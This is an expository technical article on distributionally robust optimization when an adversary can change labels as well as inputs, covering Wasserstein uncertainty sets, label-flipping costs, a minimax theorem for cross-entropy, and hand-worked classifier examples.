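# Distributional robustness when the adversary can change labels as well as inputs

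## Adversarial training, label noise and distributions over input-label pairs

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or the text of an email, and returns a label from a fixed list. Engineers usually collect examples with known labels and use an algorithm to find a function that fits them. The resulting classifier often fails on later inputs that differ even slightly from those examples. Adversarial training, a widely used remedy, fits the classifier to copies of the inputs that have been deliberately altered to make them harder to classify, but keeps the labels unchanged. Distributionally robust optimization, an older idea from operations research, assumes an adversary who can alter the distribution of the data up to some limit. Because this is a distribution over input-label pairs, the adversary can change labels as well as inputs.

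### From average loss to adversarial training

An input-label pair $(x, y)$ is one example, made up of an input $x$ and its label $y$. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2019) uses the example of a spam filter, where $x$ records how often certain keywords occur in an email and $y$ is $+1$ for likely spam and $-1$ otherwise. The simplest classifier for such data is linear. It predicts the sign of a score $\langle w, x\rangle$, which is a weighted sum of the entries of $x$. The margin is the label times the score. A correct prediction has a positive margin, which grows with confidence.

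A loss function assigns a number to the prediction on one example, with larger numbers for worse predictions. The zero-one loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so its average over a dataset is the error rate (a margin of exactly zero counts as an error). This loss is flat except where it jumps between 0 and 1, so algorithms that improve a model by following slopes can do little with it. Most training uses cross-entropy instead, which is $-\log q(y \mid x)$, where $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives the recorded label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. For a linear classifier whose probabilities follow the logistic curve, cross-entropy becomes the logloss, $\log(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$.

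Ordinary training picks the model with the smallest average loss over the $N$ training examples. This average is the expected loss under the empirical distribution, the joint distribution over input-label pairs that puts probability $1/N$ on each training example.

Adversarial training changes one thing in this recipe. Before the algorithm computes the loss on an example, it replaces the input with the worst one within distance $\epsilon$:

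$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{x' :\, d(x_i, x') \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $f_\theta$ the model, $\ell$ the loss and $d$ a distance between inputs, such as the largest change to any single pixel. Wang, Aeron and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Machine Learning via Privacy/Rate-Distortion Theory*, describe the problem as a two-player game in which the adversary picks a new input for each example after the model is fixed. The attack leaves the label $y_i$ unchanged, so the formula is appropriate only if the recorded label is correct and stays correct for every input within distance $\epsilon$. Both assumptions are reasonable for a photograph of a cat with slightly altered grey levels. They are less reasonable when hurried annotators supplied the labels, or when the meaning of a label drifts over time.

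### Two places where a label can go wrong

A training-time label change puts wrong labels in the training data, as when someone clicks "spam" on a newsletter they once signed up for. The filter learns from the wrong label but later faces ordinary email with ordinary labels. Such errors are usually called label noise, whether they come from accident or attack. In a deployment-time label change, the training data is correct, but the relation between inputs and labels shifts after training. For example, a phrase that once indicated a scam starts to appear in legitimate invoices, and a filter that learned the old relation misclassifies them.

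The two problems have separate histories. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the phrase "distributional robustness" to the statistician Peter Huber, who worked on contaminated data. Huber's model treats the observed data as a mixture of the true distribution and an arbitrary one. More recent models let a fraction of the data points be replaced by arbitrary ones, in a way that depends on the data. In these models, the statistician tries to learn about the true distribution despite the contamination, whereas distributionally robust optimization starts from the observed data and looks for decisions that still perform well under worse distributions.

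This difference shows up in the objective. A pessimistic objective minimizes the loss under the worst distribution in a set of candidates, and an optimistic objective minimizes it under the best. Kuhn and colleagues note that the optimistic version recovers many estimators from robust statistics. This is because, when the training data already contain flipped labels, the clean distribution lies nearby, and an optimistic learner can treat the examples it cannot fit as corrupted. A pessimistic learner with the same data guards against further flips. Its worst-case loss is still an upper bound on the clean loss if the set is wide enough to include the clean distribution, though the bound may be loose.

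### Uncertainty sets and the price of moving probability

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) chooses the model with the smallest expected loss under the worst distribution in an uncertainty set, which much of the literature calls an ambiguity set:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big].$$

DRO depends heavily on the choice of the set $\mathcal{P}$. Herbert Scarf, who is usually credited as the pioneer according to Kuhn and colleagues, studied a newsvendor in 1958 who knows only the mean and variance of demand, so $\mathcal{P}$ contained every distribution with that mean and variance. Such sets are too broad, because very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, and some of them are implausible. Later work therefore used all distributions within a chosen distance of a reference distribution, normally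 the empirical one. If the distance is zero, the set contains only the reference distribution and DRO reduces to ordinary training.

We can measure the distance between two distributions by the cost of turning one into the other. If the distributions are two piles of sand of equal weight, a coupling is a plan for reshaping the first pile into the second that specifies how much sand moves from each origin to each destination. Formally, it is a joint distribution over an old input-label pair, which follows the reference distribution, and a new pair, which follows the target. The transport cost $c((x,y),(x',y'))$ is the cost of turning one unit of $(x,y)$ into $(x',y')$. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average cost over all couplings, and the Wasserstein ball of radius $\epsilon$ contains every distribution that the adversary can reach from the reference at an average cost of at most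 $\epsilon$.

Such a ball makes sense even without an attacker. In the tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) interpret the radius as the largest estimation error against which the decision-maker wants protection, with "nature" as the adversary. They report that for $N$ examples in $m$ dimensions, the distance between the empirical and true distributions falls roughly as $N^{-1/m}$, so halving it in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as many examples. A ball that contains the true distribution with high confidence can therefore be very large. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2019) cite a result that much smaller radii, of order $N^{-1/2}$, are asymptotically optimal, even though such balls are too small to contain the true distribution with constant confidence.

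For labels, the important choice is the transport cost. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues use

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \|x - x'\| + \kappa \cdot \mathbf{1}[y \ne y'],$$

that is, the distance between the inputs, plus a fixed charge $\kappa$ if the label changes. This charge is the label-flipping cost. It is in the same units as distances between inputs, so $\kappa = 2$ means that flipping a label costs as much as moving an input by 2. (Anyone who rescales the inputs has to rescale $\kappa$ as well, or the trade-off changes.)

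Useful values of $\kappa$ lie between zero and infinity. If $\kappa$ is infinite, the adversary can spread the examples out over the input space but cannot change their labels. If $\kappa$ is zero, there is no penalty for changing labels, and hardly anything is worth learning because the adversary can always choose the label that is less likely under the model. Under the logloss, any nonzero score then makes the worst case worse, so the safest linear classifier gives every input a score of zero.

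In *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) interpret $\kappa$ as trust in the training labels. They equate an infinite $\kappa$ with the belief that the input fully determines the label and that the labels were recorded without error, which they consider untenable in most applications. *A First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2019) similarly treats $\kappa$ as the reliability of the label measurements. These interpretations are natural, but they blur the line between training time and deployment. The mistrust concerns labels already in the dataset, while the minimization over worst cases adds hypothetical flips to that dataset, errors included. A low $\kappa$ therefore prepares a model for further flips but does not correct the existing errors.

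The scaling of $\kappa$ also differs between papers. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, $|y - y'|$ equals 2 after a flip. In the 2015 paper by Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, the penalty for changing a label is $\kappa|y-y'|/2$, or $\kappa$ per flip. In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), it is $\kappa|y-y'|$, or $2\kappa$ per flip, so a value of $\kappa$ copied from one paper into the other is off by a factor of two.

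### A small budget, worked by hand

Suppose there are ten equally weighted training examples, so each has probability 0.1, with $\kappa = 2$ and a radius of $\epsilon = 0.2$. Flipping the label of one whole example uses $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$, which is the entire budget. The adversary can instead leave all the labels alone and move all ten inputs by 0.2 each, which also uses $10 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.2$.

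The adversary can also flip the label on only part of an example's probability. Flipping half of one example uses 0.1 of the budget and leaves a probability of 0.05 under each label at the same input. The remaining 0.1 can move all ten inputs by 0.1 each. Alternatively, the adversary can use the full 0.2 to flip a tenth of every example, so that each input has its recorded label with probability 0.9 and the opposite label with probability 0.1. The same ball therefore contains a distribution with one completely wrong label and a distribution with 10% uniform label noise. Which of them increases the expected loss more depends on the model and the loss function.

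The limit applies to the average cost, whereas in adversarial training no input may move further than $\epsilon$. Inside the Wasserstein ball, one hundredth of a single example, a mass of 0.001, can move a distance of 200, for an average cost of $0.001 \times 200 = 0.2$. Wang and colleagues point out that replacing a limit on every perturbation with a limit on the average can only strengthen the adversary.

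The ∞-Wasserstein ball, a variant of the ball, restores the stricter rule. It limits the largest distance that any probability moves, regardless of how much probability moves that far, which is why Kuhn and colleagues connect it with adversarial machine learning. In the ten-example case it would rule out label flips altogether, because a flip moves probability a distance of 2, which exceeds the radius of 0.2. A finite $\kappa$ is therefore not enough to give the adversary access to the labels. Under a strict limit the radius must also be at least $\kappa$, whereas under an average limit any positive radius lets the adversary flip labels for some share of the probability.

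### The dual formula

Finding the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball looks hopeless at first, since the ball contains infinitely many distributions, continuous ones among them. Even checking membership can be intractable. Kuhn and colleagues note in their tutorial that computing the Wasserstein distance between a uniform distribution on a cube and a distribution on just two points is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known efficient solution. The worst-case loss is often much easier to find, because of a formula that Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved in great generality. For a fixed model and the empirical distribution as reference, and with $\ell(x', y')$ short for the model's loss on the pair $(x', y')$, it reads

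$$\text{worst-case loss} = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \left\{ \lambda\epsilon + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{(x',y')} \Big[\ell(x',y') - \lambda\, c\big((x_i,y_i),(x',y')\big)\Big] \right\}.$$

The formula replaces the adversary's fixed budget with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost. The adversary can then treat each training example separately, choosing the pair $(x', y')$ that maximizes the loss minus this penalty. The term $\lambda\epsilon$ adds back the penalty for a transport cost of $\epsilon$, the full budget.

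The expression in braces is an upper bound on the worst-case loss for every multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$. To see this, take any coupling within the budget. The average loss after the move equals the average of (loss minus $\lambda$ times cost), plus $\lambda$ times the average cost. The first term is at most the average of the separate maxima, and the second is at most $\lambda\epsilon$. Proving that the bound is exact at the best $\lambda$ is harder and requires the theorem.

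According to Blanchet and Murthy, if the optimal multiplier $\lambda$ is positive, a worst-case plan uses the whole budget, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which the worst-case expected loss increases with the budget. If $\lambda$ is zero, the budget is already enough to move all the probability to where the loss is highest, so a larger budget would not increase the worst-case expected loss.

Suppose that the loss is zero-one, that the model classifies all ten examples correctly, and that every input lies at a distance of 5 from the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction changes. The adversary can cause an error by moving an input to the boundary, a distance of 5, or by flipping its label, which counts as a distance of 2. Flipping has the smaller distance, so each maximum in the formula equals $\max(0, 1 - 2\lambda)$, and the worst-case error rate is the smallest value of $0.2\lambda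 + \max(0, 1 - 2\lambda)$. This is 0.1, at $\lambda = 0.5$, which matches the hand count of one flipped example in ten. If the radius grows by 0.02, the worst-case error rate grows by $0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.01$, equivalent to a tenth of another flip.

With $\kappa$ infinite, each error uses 5 units of the adversary's budget, and the worst-case error rate drops to 4%. If the inputs are instead 0.1 from the boundary, all ten can reach it using half the budget. The worst-case error rate is then 100% and the multiplier $\lambda$ is zero, whether $\kappa$ is 2 or infinite. For the zero-one loss, permission to flip labels therefore matters only for correctly classified examples that lie further than $\kappa$ from the boundary.

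The theorem requires the cost to be zero only when the two pairs are identical, which strictly excludes $\kappa = 0$. It also requires the loss to be upper semicontinuous, which holds for the zero-one loss if a margin of zero counts as an error. If the loss grows faster than the transport cost as inputs move away, the worst-case loss is infinite for every positive radius, because the adversary can move a small amount of probability far enough to make the expected loss arbitrarily large. The squared loss of a linear model grows too fast in this sense under the cost above, but the logloss, which grows at most linearly, does not.

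For two labels, the maximum for example $i$ splits into a choice between keeping the label and flipping it:

$$\max\Big\{ \max_{x'}\big[\ell(x', y_i) - \lambda\|x_i - x'\|\big], \;\; \max_{x'}\big[\ell(x', -y_i) - \lambda\|x_i - x'\|\big] - \lambda\kappa \Big\}.$$

If the adversary keeps the recorded label, the problem is a softened form of adversarial training, with a penalty on distance instead of a hard limit. Flipping the label gives the same problem with the opposite label and an added penalty of $\lambda\kappa$. As $\kappa$ grows, this penalty rules out flipping for more examples, and at $\kappa = \infty$ the adversary can change only inputs. If the input is unchanged, a flip increases the adversary's objective when the loss on the opposite label exceeds the loss on the recorded one by more than $\lambda\kappa$. Under cross-entropy, that gap is largest for the examples that the model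 classifies correctly with the most confidence, so an adversary who changes only labels flips those first.

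## The general problem: an adversary who picks any joint distribution from a set

The dual formula gives the worst-case loss of one fixed model. Training also involves choosing the model, and changing the model can change which distribution is worst. For cross-entropy, Wang and colleagues solve the two problems together, assuming the classifier can be any function from inputs to label probabilities. Their theorem covers changed labels as well as changed inputs because it requires only that the uncertainty set be closed and convex.

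### From one worst input to a set of joint distributions

In adversarial training, the adversary sees the model and picks one new input $Z$ within distance $\epsilon$ of each $X$. A random adversary instead picks a probability distribution over new inputs for each pair, $P(Z \mid X, Y)$, with all of its probability within distance $\epsilon$ of $X$. Against a fixed model, randomness can't increase the expected loss beyond what the first adversary can achieve, because the expected loss of a random choice is an average over permitted inputs, and an average cannot exceed the loss at the worst of them. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves that the worst-case expected loss is the same for both adversaries when the loss is bounded.

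The next problem in the chain limits only the average distance, $\mathbb{E}[d(X,Z)] \le \epsilon$, so the adversary is at least as strong as before, as the previous section explained.

The label stays the same in all three problems. But the expected loss depends only on the joint distribution of the new input and the label, so Wang and colleagues drop the perturbation and let the adversary choose that joint distribution from a set $\mathcal{D}$. This is the DRO problem of the previous section, with $\mathcal{D}$ as the uncertainty set. Only $\mathcal{D}$ limits how the adversary can change labels. If $\mathcal{D}$ is a Wasserstein ball, that limit depends on the transport cost.

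| Problem | Cost of turning $(x,y)$ into $(x',y')$ | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Worst input, or random input, within a strict limit $\epsilon$ | 0 if $d(x,x') \le \epsilon$ and $y = y'$; infinite otherwise | any |
| Random input with an average limit $\epsilon$ | $d(x,x')$ if $y = y'$; infinite otherwise | $\epsilon$ |
| Inputs and labels with a joint average limit $\epsilon$ | $d(x,x') + \kappa \cdot \mathbf{1}[y \ne y']$ | $\epsilon$ |

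The cost in the first row is zero for every permitted move and infinite for every other move, so the radius has no effect. Meunier and colleagues show that the resulting ball is exactly the set of distributions that a random adversary with a strict limit can produce, and that this set is convex and compact. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) reaches a similar game through the ∞-Wasserstein distance. Later work, covered in the next section, proves that DRO contains adversarial training for the whole family of Wasserstein distances. The cost in the last row is still used, for instance in *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026).

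Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues (2023), in *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that an infinite transport cost outside a chosen set keeps probability inside that set. A designer could therefore assign a low cost to changing the label "cat" to "lynx" and forbid changing it to "truck".

### What a fixed label guarantees

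Much of the theory of adversarial training keeps the infinite label cost. Kim and Kwon (2026) adopt it in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, which studies how the adversarial loss on a finite sample fluctuates around its expected value. They note that the adversary therefore cannot change how common each label is.

When the labels are fixed, the smallest worst-case cross-entropy never exceeds the entropy of the class proportions, $H(Y)$. Suppose that 10% of email is spam, and that a filter ignores its input and always gives spam a probability of 0.1. Its expected cross-entropy is $-0.1\log 0.1 - 0.9\log 0.9 = 0.325$, whatever the adversary does to the inputs. The best robust filter does at least as well.

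The guarantee no longer holds once the adversary can change labels. If the adversary can relabel enough legitimate mail to make half of all mail spam, the loss of the same filter rises to $0.5 \times 2.303 + 0.5 \times 0.105 = 1.20$. The only upper bound that still holds for two labels is $\log 2 = 0.693$, achieved by the filter that gives each label a probability of one half. So by this measure, letting the adversary change labels matters most when one class is rare.

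### The theorem for cross-entropy

The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ measures how uncertain the label remains for someone who knows the input:

$$H_p(Y \mid X) = -\sum_x p(x) \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log p(y \mid x).$$

An input whose label is certain contributes nothing. An input with two equally likely labels contributes 0.693 times its probability. These numbers are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. When two labels have probabilities $m$ and $1-m$, we write $h(m)$ for $-m\log m - (1-m)\log(1-m)$.

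Now let $q(y \mid x)$ be the classifier's probabilities, which Wang and colleagues call a decision rule. Its expected cross-entropy under a distribution $p$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[-\log q(Y \mid X)] = H_p(Y \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_{X \sim p}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid X) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid X)\big)\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the rule's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. So if $p$ is known, the best rule is the posterior $p(y \mid x)$, the true label probabilities given the input, and its loss is the conditional entropy.

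The theorem extends this to an unknown $p$. For finite sets of inputs and labels and any closed, convex $\mathcal{D}$,

$$\min_q \max_{p \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{E}_p[-\log q(Y \mid X)] \;=\; \max_{p \in \mathcal{D}} \min_q \mathbb{E}_p[-\log q(Y \mid X)] \;=\; \max_{p \in \mathcal{D}} H_p(Y \mid X) \;=:\; h^*.$$

In the left expression, the classifier moves first and the adversary responds, while in the middle one the adversary commits to a distribution and the classifier responds. Both orders give the same value, which is the largest conditional entropy of any distribution in the set. So instead of searching over pairs of rules and attacks, we can search for the distribution that leaves the labels most uncertain given the inputs.

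The second equality follows from the decomposition, since the best response to a known $p$ has loss $H_p(Y \mid X)$. The left side is at least as large as the middle, because an adversary who sees the rule first cannot do worse. We still have to find one rule whose loss is at most $h^*$ against every distribution in $\mathcal{D}$.

The natural candidate is the posterior $q^*$ of the distribution $p^*$ with the largest conditional entropy. Assume for simplicity that $p^*$ gives every input-label pair some probability, and suppose that $q^*$ has a loss greater than $h^*$ under some other $p$ in $\mathcal{D}$. The mixture $p_t = (1-t)p^* + tp$ is also in $\mathcal{D}$ because $\mathcal{D}$ is convex. The loss of $q^*$ is linear in the distribution, so under $p_t$ it exceeds $h^*$ by an amount proportional to $t$. The conditional entropy of $p_t$ equals this loss minus a KL term that shrinks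 like $t^2$. For small $t$ the conditional entropy of $p_t$ is therefore greater than $h^*$, which contradicts the choice of $p^*$.

The full proof also has to deal with pairs of zero probability. For each $p$ in $\mathcal{D}$, Wang and colleagues consider the set of rules with loss at most $h^*$ under $p$. If two of these sets had no rule in common, there would be a mixture of the two distributions under which every rule had loss greater than $h^*$, which is impossible. So any two of the sets share a rule. They extend this to any finite number of sets, and then to all of $\mathcal{D}$ by compactness. A second theorem gives the same equality for continuous inputs, except that there may be no rule or no distribution that attains the value exactly.

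The idea predates adversarial examples. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, trace it back at least to Flemming Topsøe's work of 1979. In their version, the decision-maker predicts an outcome without seeing any input, and the maximum-entropy distribution is the safest prediction under logarithmic loss. They decline to recommend the principle and note that minimax methods have problems of their own. *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (Farnia and Tse, 2016) includes inputs, but the strong form of its result needs a continuity condition that can fail when the adversary changes how common each input is.

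The title of the paper by Wang and colleagues refers to a different use of the middle problem, releasing data while hiding a sensitive attribute $Y$. The goal there is also to find a small distortion that makes $Y$ hard to infer. The distortion doesn't change $Y$, so $H(Y)$ is constant, and maximizing the conditional entropy is the same as minimizing the information that the released data carry about $Y$. This equivalence fails for an adversary who can change labels, because such an adversary can also raise $H(Y \mid X)$ by making the classes more evenly balanced, even if the inputs carry as much information about the labels as before.

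### Why the adversary needs randomness to move first

Convexity makes the order of moves irrelevant, but deterministic attacks do not form a convex set. Wang and colleagues show the difference with an example in which inputs and labels both take integer values from 0 to 4. The clean data contain only the pairs (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4), with probability 1/3 each. The adversary can move an input by at most 1 and cannot change labels.

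The best attack moves input 0 to 1, input 4 to 3, and input 2 to 1 or 3 with probability 1/2 each. Inputs 1 and 3 then each have probability 1/2. At input 1 the label is 0 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, and input 3 is the mirror image. The conditional entropy of the label given the input is $h(1/3) = 0.637$ nats.

A deterministic adversary has to move input 2 entirely to input 1 or entirely to input 3. Suppose it always picks input 1. A classifier chosen in response can then predict label 4 at input 3 with certainty and no loss. Labels 0 and 2 are equally likely at input 1, which has probability 2/3, so the expected loss is $\tfrac{2}{3}\log 2 = 0.462$ nats. When the adversary moves second, it does not need to randomize. The best rule gives label 2 the same probability at inputs 1 and 3, so moving input 2 to either one causes the same loss, and the value is again 0.637 nats.

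The classifier may also need randomness if it predicts single labels rather than probabilities. Meunier and colleagues give an example in which an adversary can fool either of two simple classifiers on every input, but choosing between them by coin toss reduces the error rate under attack from 1 to 3/4. Under cross-entropy, the classifier already outputs probabilities, so it doesn't need to randomize.

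An adversary who commits to a distribution in advance needs one that hurts every classifier at once, and this may differ from the best attack against a single classifier. Shafiee and colleagues computed both for an image classification task. The best response to a given classifier produced images that fooled only the algorithm, whereas images from the adversary's equilibrium strategy could also deceive a human. This fits the theorem, because an attack that leaves every possible classifier uncertain has to remove the evidence about the label, which people also need.

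### Inputs that the worst distribution never reaches

A posterior exists only at inputs with positive probability, but a classifier has to return an output for every input. If some entropy-maximizing distribution gives every input positive probability, the optimal rule is unique and equals that distribution's posterior. The rule is also unique if each input has positive probability under at least one entropy-maximizing distribution. Otherwise there can be many optimal rules, all of which must keep the loss at or below $h^*$ under every distribution in $\mathcal{D}$.

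In the five-point example, the worst distribution puts probability only on inputs 1 and 3, not on the clean inputs 0, 2 and 4. An optimal rule must still give label 0 a probability of at least 2/3 at input 0, label 2 at least 1/3 at input 2, and label 4 at least 2/3 at input 4. If any of these probabilities were lower, the adversary would gain by leaving that input unchanged. All rules that meet these thresholds have the same worst-case loss of 0.637, but their losses on clean data range from 0 to 0.637. Worst-case loss alone therefore gives a designer no reason to choose a rule that does better on clean data.

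García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, find the same ambiguity for continuous inputs. With a strict limit $\epsilon$, predictions at points more than $\epsilon$ from all of the data do not affect the objective.

They mainly use the idealized problem to find a lower bound on the worst-case loss of any neural network. Its value is such a bound because no network can have a smaller worst-case loss than the best unrestricted rule. They derive a formula for this bound under cross-entropy, with labels fixed, and compute it for 200 handwritten digits from MNIST, 50 each of 1, 4, 7 and 9. The bound increases with the perturbation limit and is tighter than the one that earlier work derived from the zero-one loss. Even at this size, the solver did not converge for large perturbations under one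 of the two distances they tried. In a smaller test with three equally common classes, the bound levels off at $\log 3$, the entropy of the class proportions, as it must when labels cannot change.

### What robustness costs on clean data

The decomposition of the loss also gives the price of robustness. Let $\mu$ be the clean distribution and $q^*$ an optimal robust rule. Then

$$H_\mu(Y \mid X) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\mu[-\log q^*(Y \mid X)] \;\le\; h^*.$$

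The first quantity is the loss of the best ordinary rule on clean data, and the second is the loss of the robust rule on the same data. The gap between them is the KL divergence between the clean posterior and the robust rule. The upper bound holds because $\mu$ is one of the distributions in $\mathcal{D}$. Both ends of the range are possible, as the optimal rules in the five-point example show, so the inequality alone does not prove that robustness increases the loss on clean data.

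Wang and colleagues measured how robustness affects loss in a small numerical study. They drew a random distribution over five inputs and five labels, with $H(Y) \approx 1.6$ and $H(Y \mid X) \approx 0.34$ nats. They computed optimal rules for Wasserstein balls with radii from 0 to 2, defined by the squared distance between inputs, then attacked each rule at radii across the same range. At each attack radius, the rule designed for that radius had the lowest loss. Rules designed for larger radii did worse on clean data. The rule for radius 1.95 ignored the input and returned the class proportions, so its loss was about 1.6 with or without an attack, nearly five times the clean loss of an ordinary rule.

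The study assigned an infinite cost to any change of label, so the convergence to $H(Y)$ reflects the ceiling for fixed labels. The study contains no evidence on what happens when labels can change. The theorem covers that case, but the paper does not work it out.

### Two inputs with labels that can change

This calculation, which is not from the paper, fills the gap for the simplest case. The input space contains only two inputs, $a$ and $b$, which are a distance $R = 10$ apart. Input $a$ always has label $+1$, input $b$ always has label $-1$, and each has weight 1/2. The transport cost is the distance between inputs, plus $\kappa = 2$ if the label changes, and the radius is 0.2.

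Two of the four possible pairs, $(a, -1)$ and $(b, +1)$, which we call errors, are absent from the clean data. The adversary can produce the error $(a,-1)$ by flipping the label of $(a,+1)$, at a cost of 2 per unit of probability, or by moving $(b,-1)$ to $a$, at a cost of 10. An error therefore costs at least $\min(R, \kappa) = 2$ per unit of probability, so the total probability of errors is at most $0.2/2 = 0.1$.

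For a given total $m \le 1/2$, the conditional entropy is largest when errors make up the same share of the probability at both inputs, because $h$ is concave, and it then equals $h(m)$. So the worst distribution flips the label on a tenth of the probability at each input, the value is $h(0.1) = 0.325$ nats, and the best rule gives the clean label a probability of 0.9. As a check, this rule's loss is 0.105 on a clean pair and 2.303 on an error, so with at most 10% errors its expected loss is at most $0.9 \times 0.105 + 0.1 \times 2.303 = 0.325$.

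With labels fixed, every error has a cost of 10, so the total probability of errors is at most 0.02. The value is then $h(0.02) = 0.098$ nats, and the best rule gives the clean label a probability of 0.98. The table compares these rules with two extremes, certainty and a coin toss.

| Probability given to the clean label | Clean loss | Worst loss, labels fixed | Worst loss, $\kappa = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
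| 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.098 | 0.409 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.149 | 0.325 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

A designer who wrongly assumes that labels are fixed picks 0.98 and has a worst-case loss of 0.409 instead of 0.325. The opposite mistake raises the worst-case loss from 0.098 to 0.149, and the clean loss from 0.020 to 0.105. Both rules predict the same label at each input, so their error rates on clean data are identical. The label-flipping adversary has changed only the classifier's confidence. (Label smoothing, a common training method that replaces certain labels with slightly uncertain ones, aims at the same kind of prediction.)

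Unlike in the five-point example, the classifier cannot recover the clean loss by being certain at the clean inputs, because the adversary can flip the labels there without moving the inputs.

Increasing the radius makes the rule less confident until, at a radius of $\kappa/2 = 1$, the adversary can move half of the probability at each input to the other label. The labels then carry no information, the value is $\log 2$, and the best rule is a coin toss. If the labels were fixed, the adversary would need a radius of $R/2 = 5$ to achieve this with the two inputs. For any dataset with two labels, a radius of $\kappa/2$ is enough to make a coin toss the best rule at every observed input, regardless of the number of examples or the distance between inputs. With $k$ labels, the adversary can make all labels equally likely at a radius of $\kappa(k-1)/k$.

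If $\kappa$ is 10 or more, flipping a label uses at least as much of the radius as moving an input, so allowing flips changes nothing. For smaller $\kappa$, allowing flips has the same effect here as increasing the radius. For example, the rule for $\kappa = 2$ and radius 0.2 is the same as the rule for fixed labels and radius 1.

That equivalence depends on there being only one distance. Take four inputs of equal weight in two pairs, with opposite labels within each pair. The inputs are 1 apart in the near pair and 10 apart in the far pair, and the pairs are too far from each other to interact. For the best rule, the log odds of giving the clean label at an input equal $\lambda$ times the lowest cost of an error there, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier in the dual formula. With a radius of 0.2 and labels fixed, the clean label gets a probability of 0.64 in the near pair and 0.996 in the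 far pair. With label flips allowed at $\kappa = 2$, the probabilities are 0.77 and 0.92. The adversary now uses part of its budget on flips in the far pair, whose cost was previously too high, and has less left for the near pair. The best rule becomes less confident about the inputs that are easy to separate and more confident about the hard ones, which no change of radius with fixed labels can achieve.

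## Neural networks trained with labels held fixed

Research on neural networks usually holds labels fixed by setting the label-flipping cost to infinity. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use such a transport cost because supervised learning is often concerned with attacks on the inputs alone. Fixing the labels also saves computation, because the maximum in the dual formula then takes one search per example instead of one for each possible label. The modeler must still choose how the adversary may divide its budget among the examples.

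### Budgets of order p

Between the average limit of the ordinary Wasserstein ball and the strict limit of the ∞-Wasserstein ball lies a whole family of limits. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is

$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big(\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[d(x,x')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the couplings that keep every label. A larger $p$ makes long moves more expensive. Suppose the radius is 0.1 and the adversary spends all of it on one of 100 training images. That image can move a distance of 10 if $p = 1$, 1 if $p = 2$, 0.46 if $p = 3$ and 0.19 if $p = 7$. In the limit $p = \infty$ it can move 0.1, and so can every other image.

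Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, proved how these adversaries compare with the pointwise one, which moves each input separately by at most $\epsilon$. For any fixed model and any $p$ from 1 to infinity,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\epsilon}\ell(x',y)\Big]\;\le\;\max_{Q:\,W_p(P,Q)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(x,y)\big],$$

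with equality at $p = \infty$.

To prove the inequality, let $T(x,y)$ be an input within $\epsilon$ of $x$ that maximizes the loss for label $y$, and replace every pair $(x,y)$ by $(T(x,y),y)$. The expected loss under the resulting distribution $\hat Q$ is the left-hand side. Pairing each original point with its replacement gives a coupling of $P$ and $\hat Q$ that moves no input further than $\epsilon$, so $\mathbb{E}[d^p] \le \epsilon^p$ and $W_p(P,\hat Q) \le \epsilon$. Therefore $\hat Q$ is in the ball, and the worst-case expected loss over the ball is at least the left-hand side.

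To prove equality at $p = \infty$, let $Q$ be any distribution in the ball. Some coupling of $P$ and $Q$ moves no probability further than $\epsilon$. The pointwise adversary could therefore have chosen each new input for the same example, so its loss is at most the maximum on the left. Averaging over the examples gives the reverse inequality.

Under the strict limit at $p = \infty$, any $\kappa$ above the radius has the same effect as an infinite $\kappa$. Image classifiers usually train with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a limit of 8/255 on the change to any pixel, so a finite $\kappa$ makes a difference for them only if it is about 0.031 or less.

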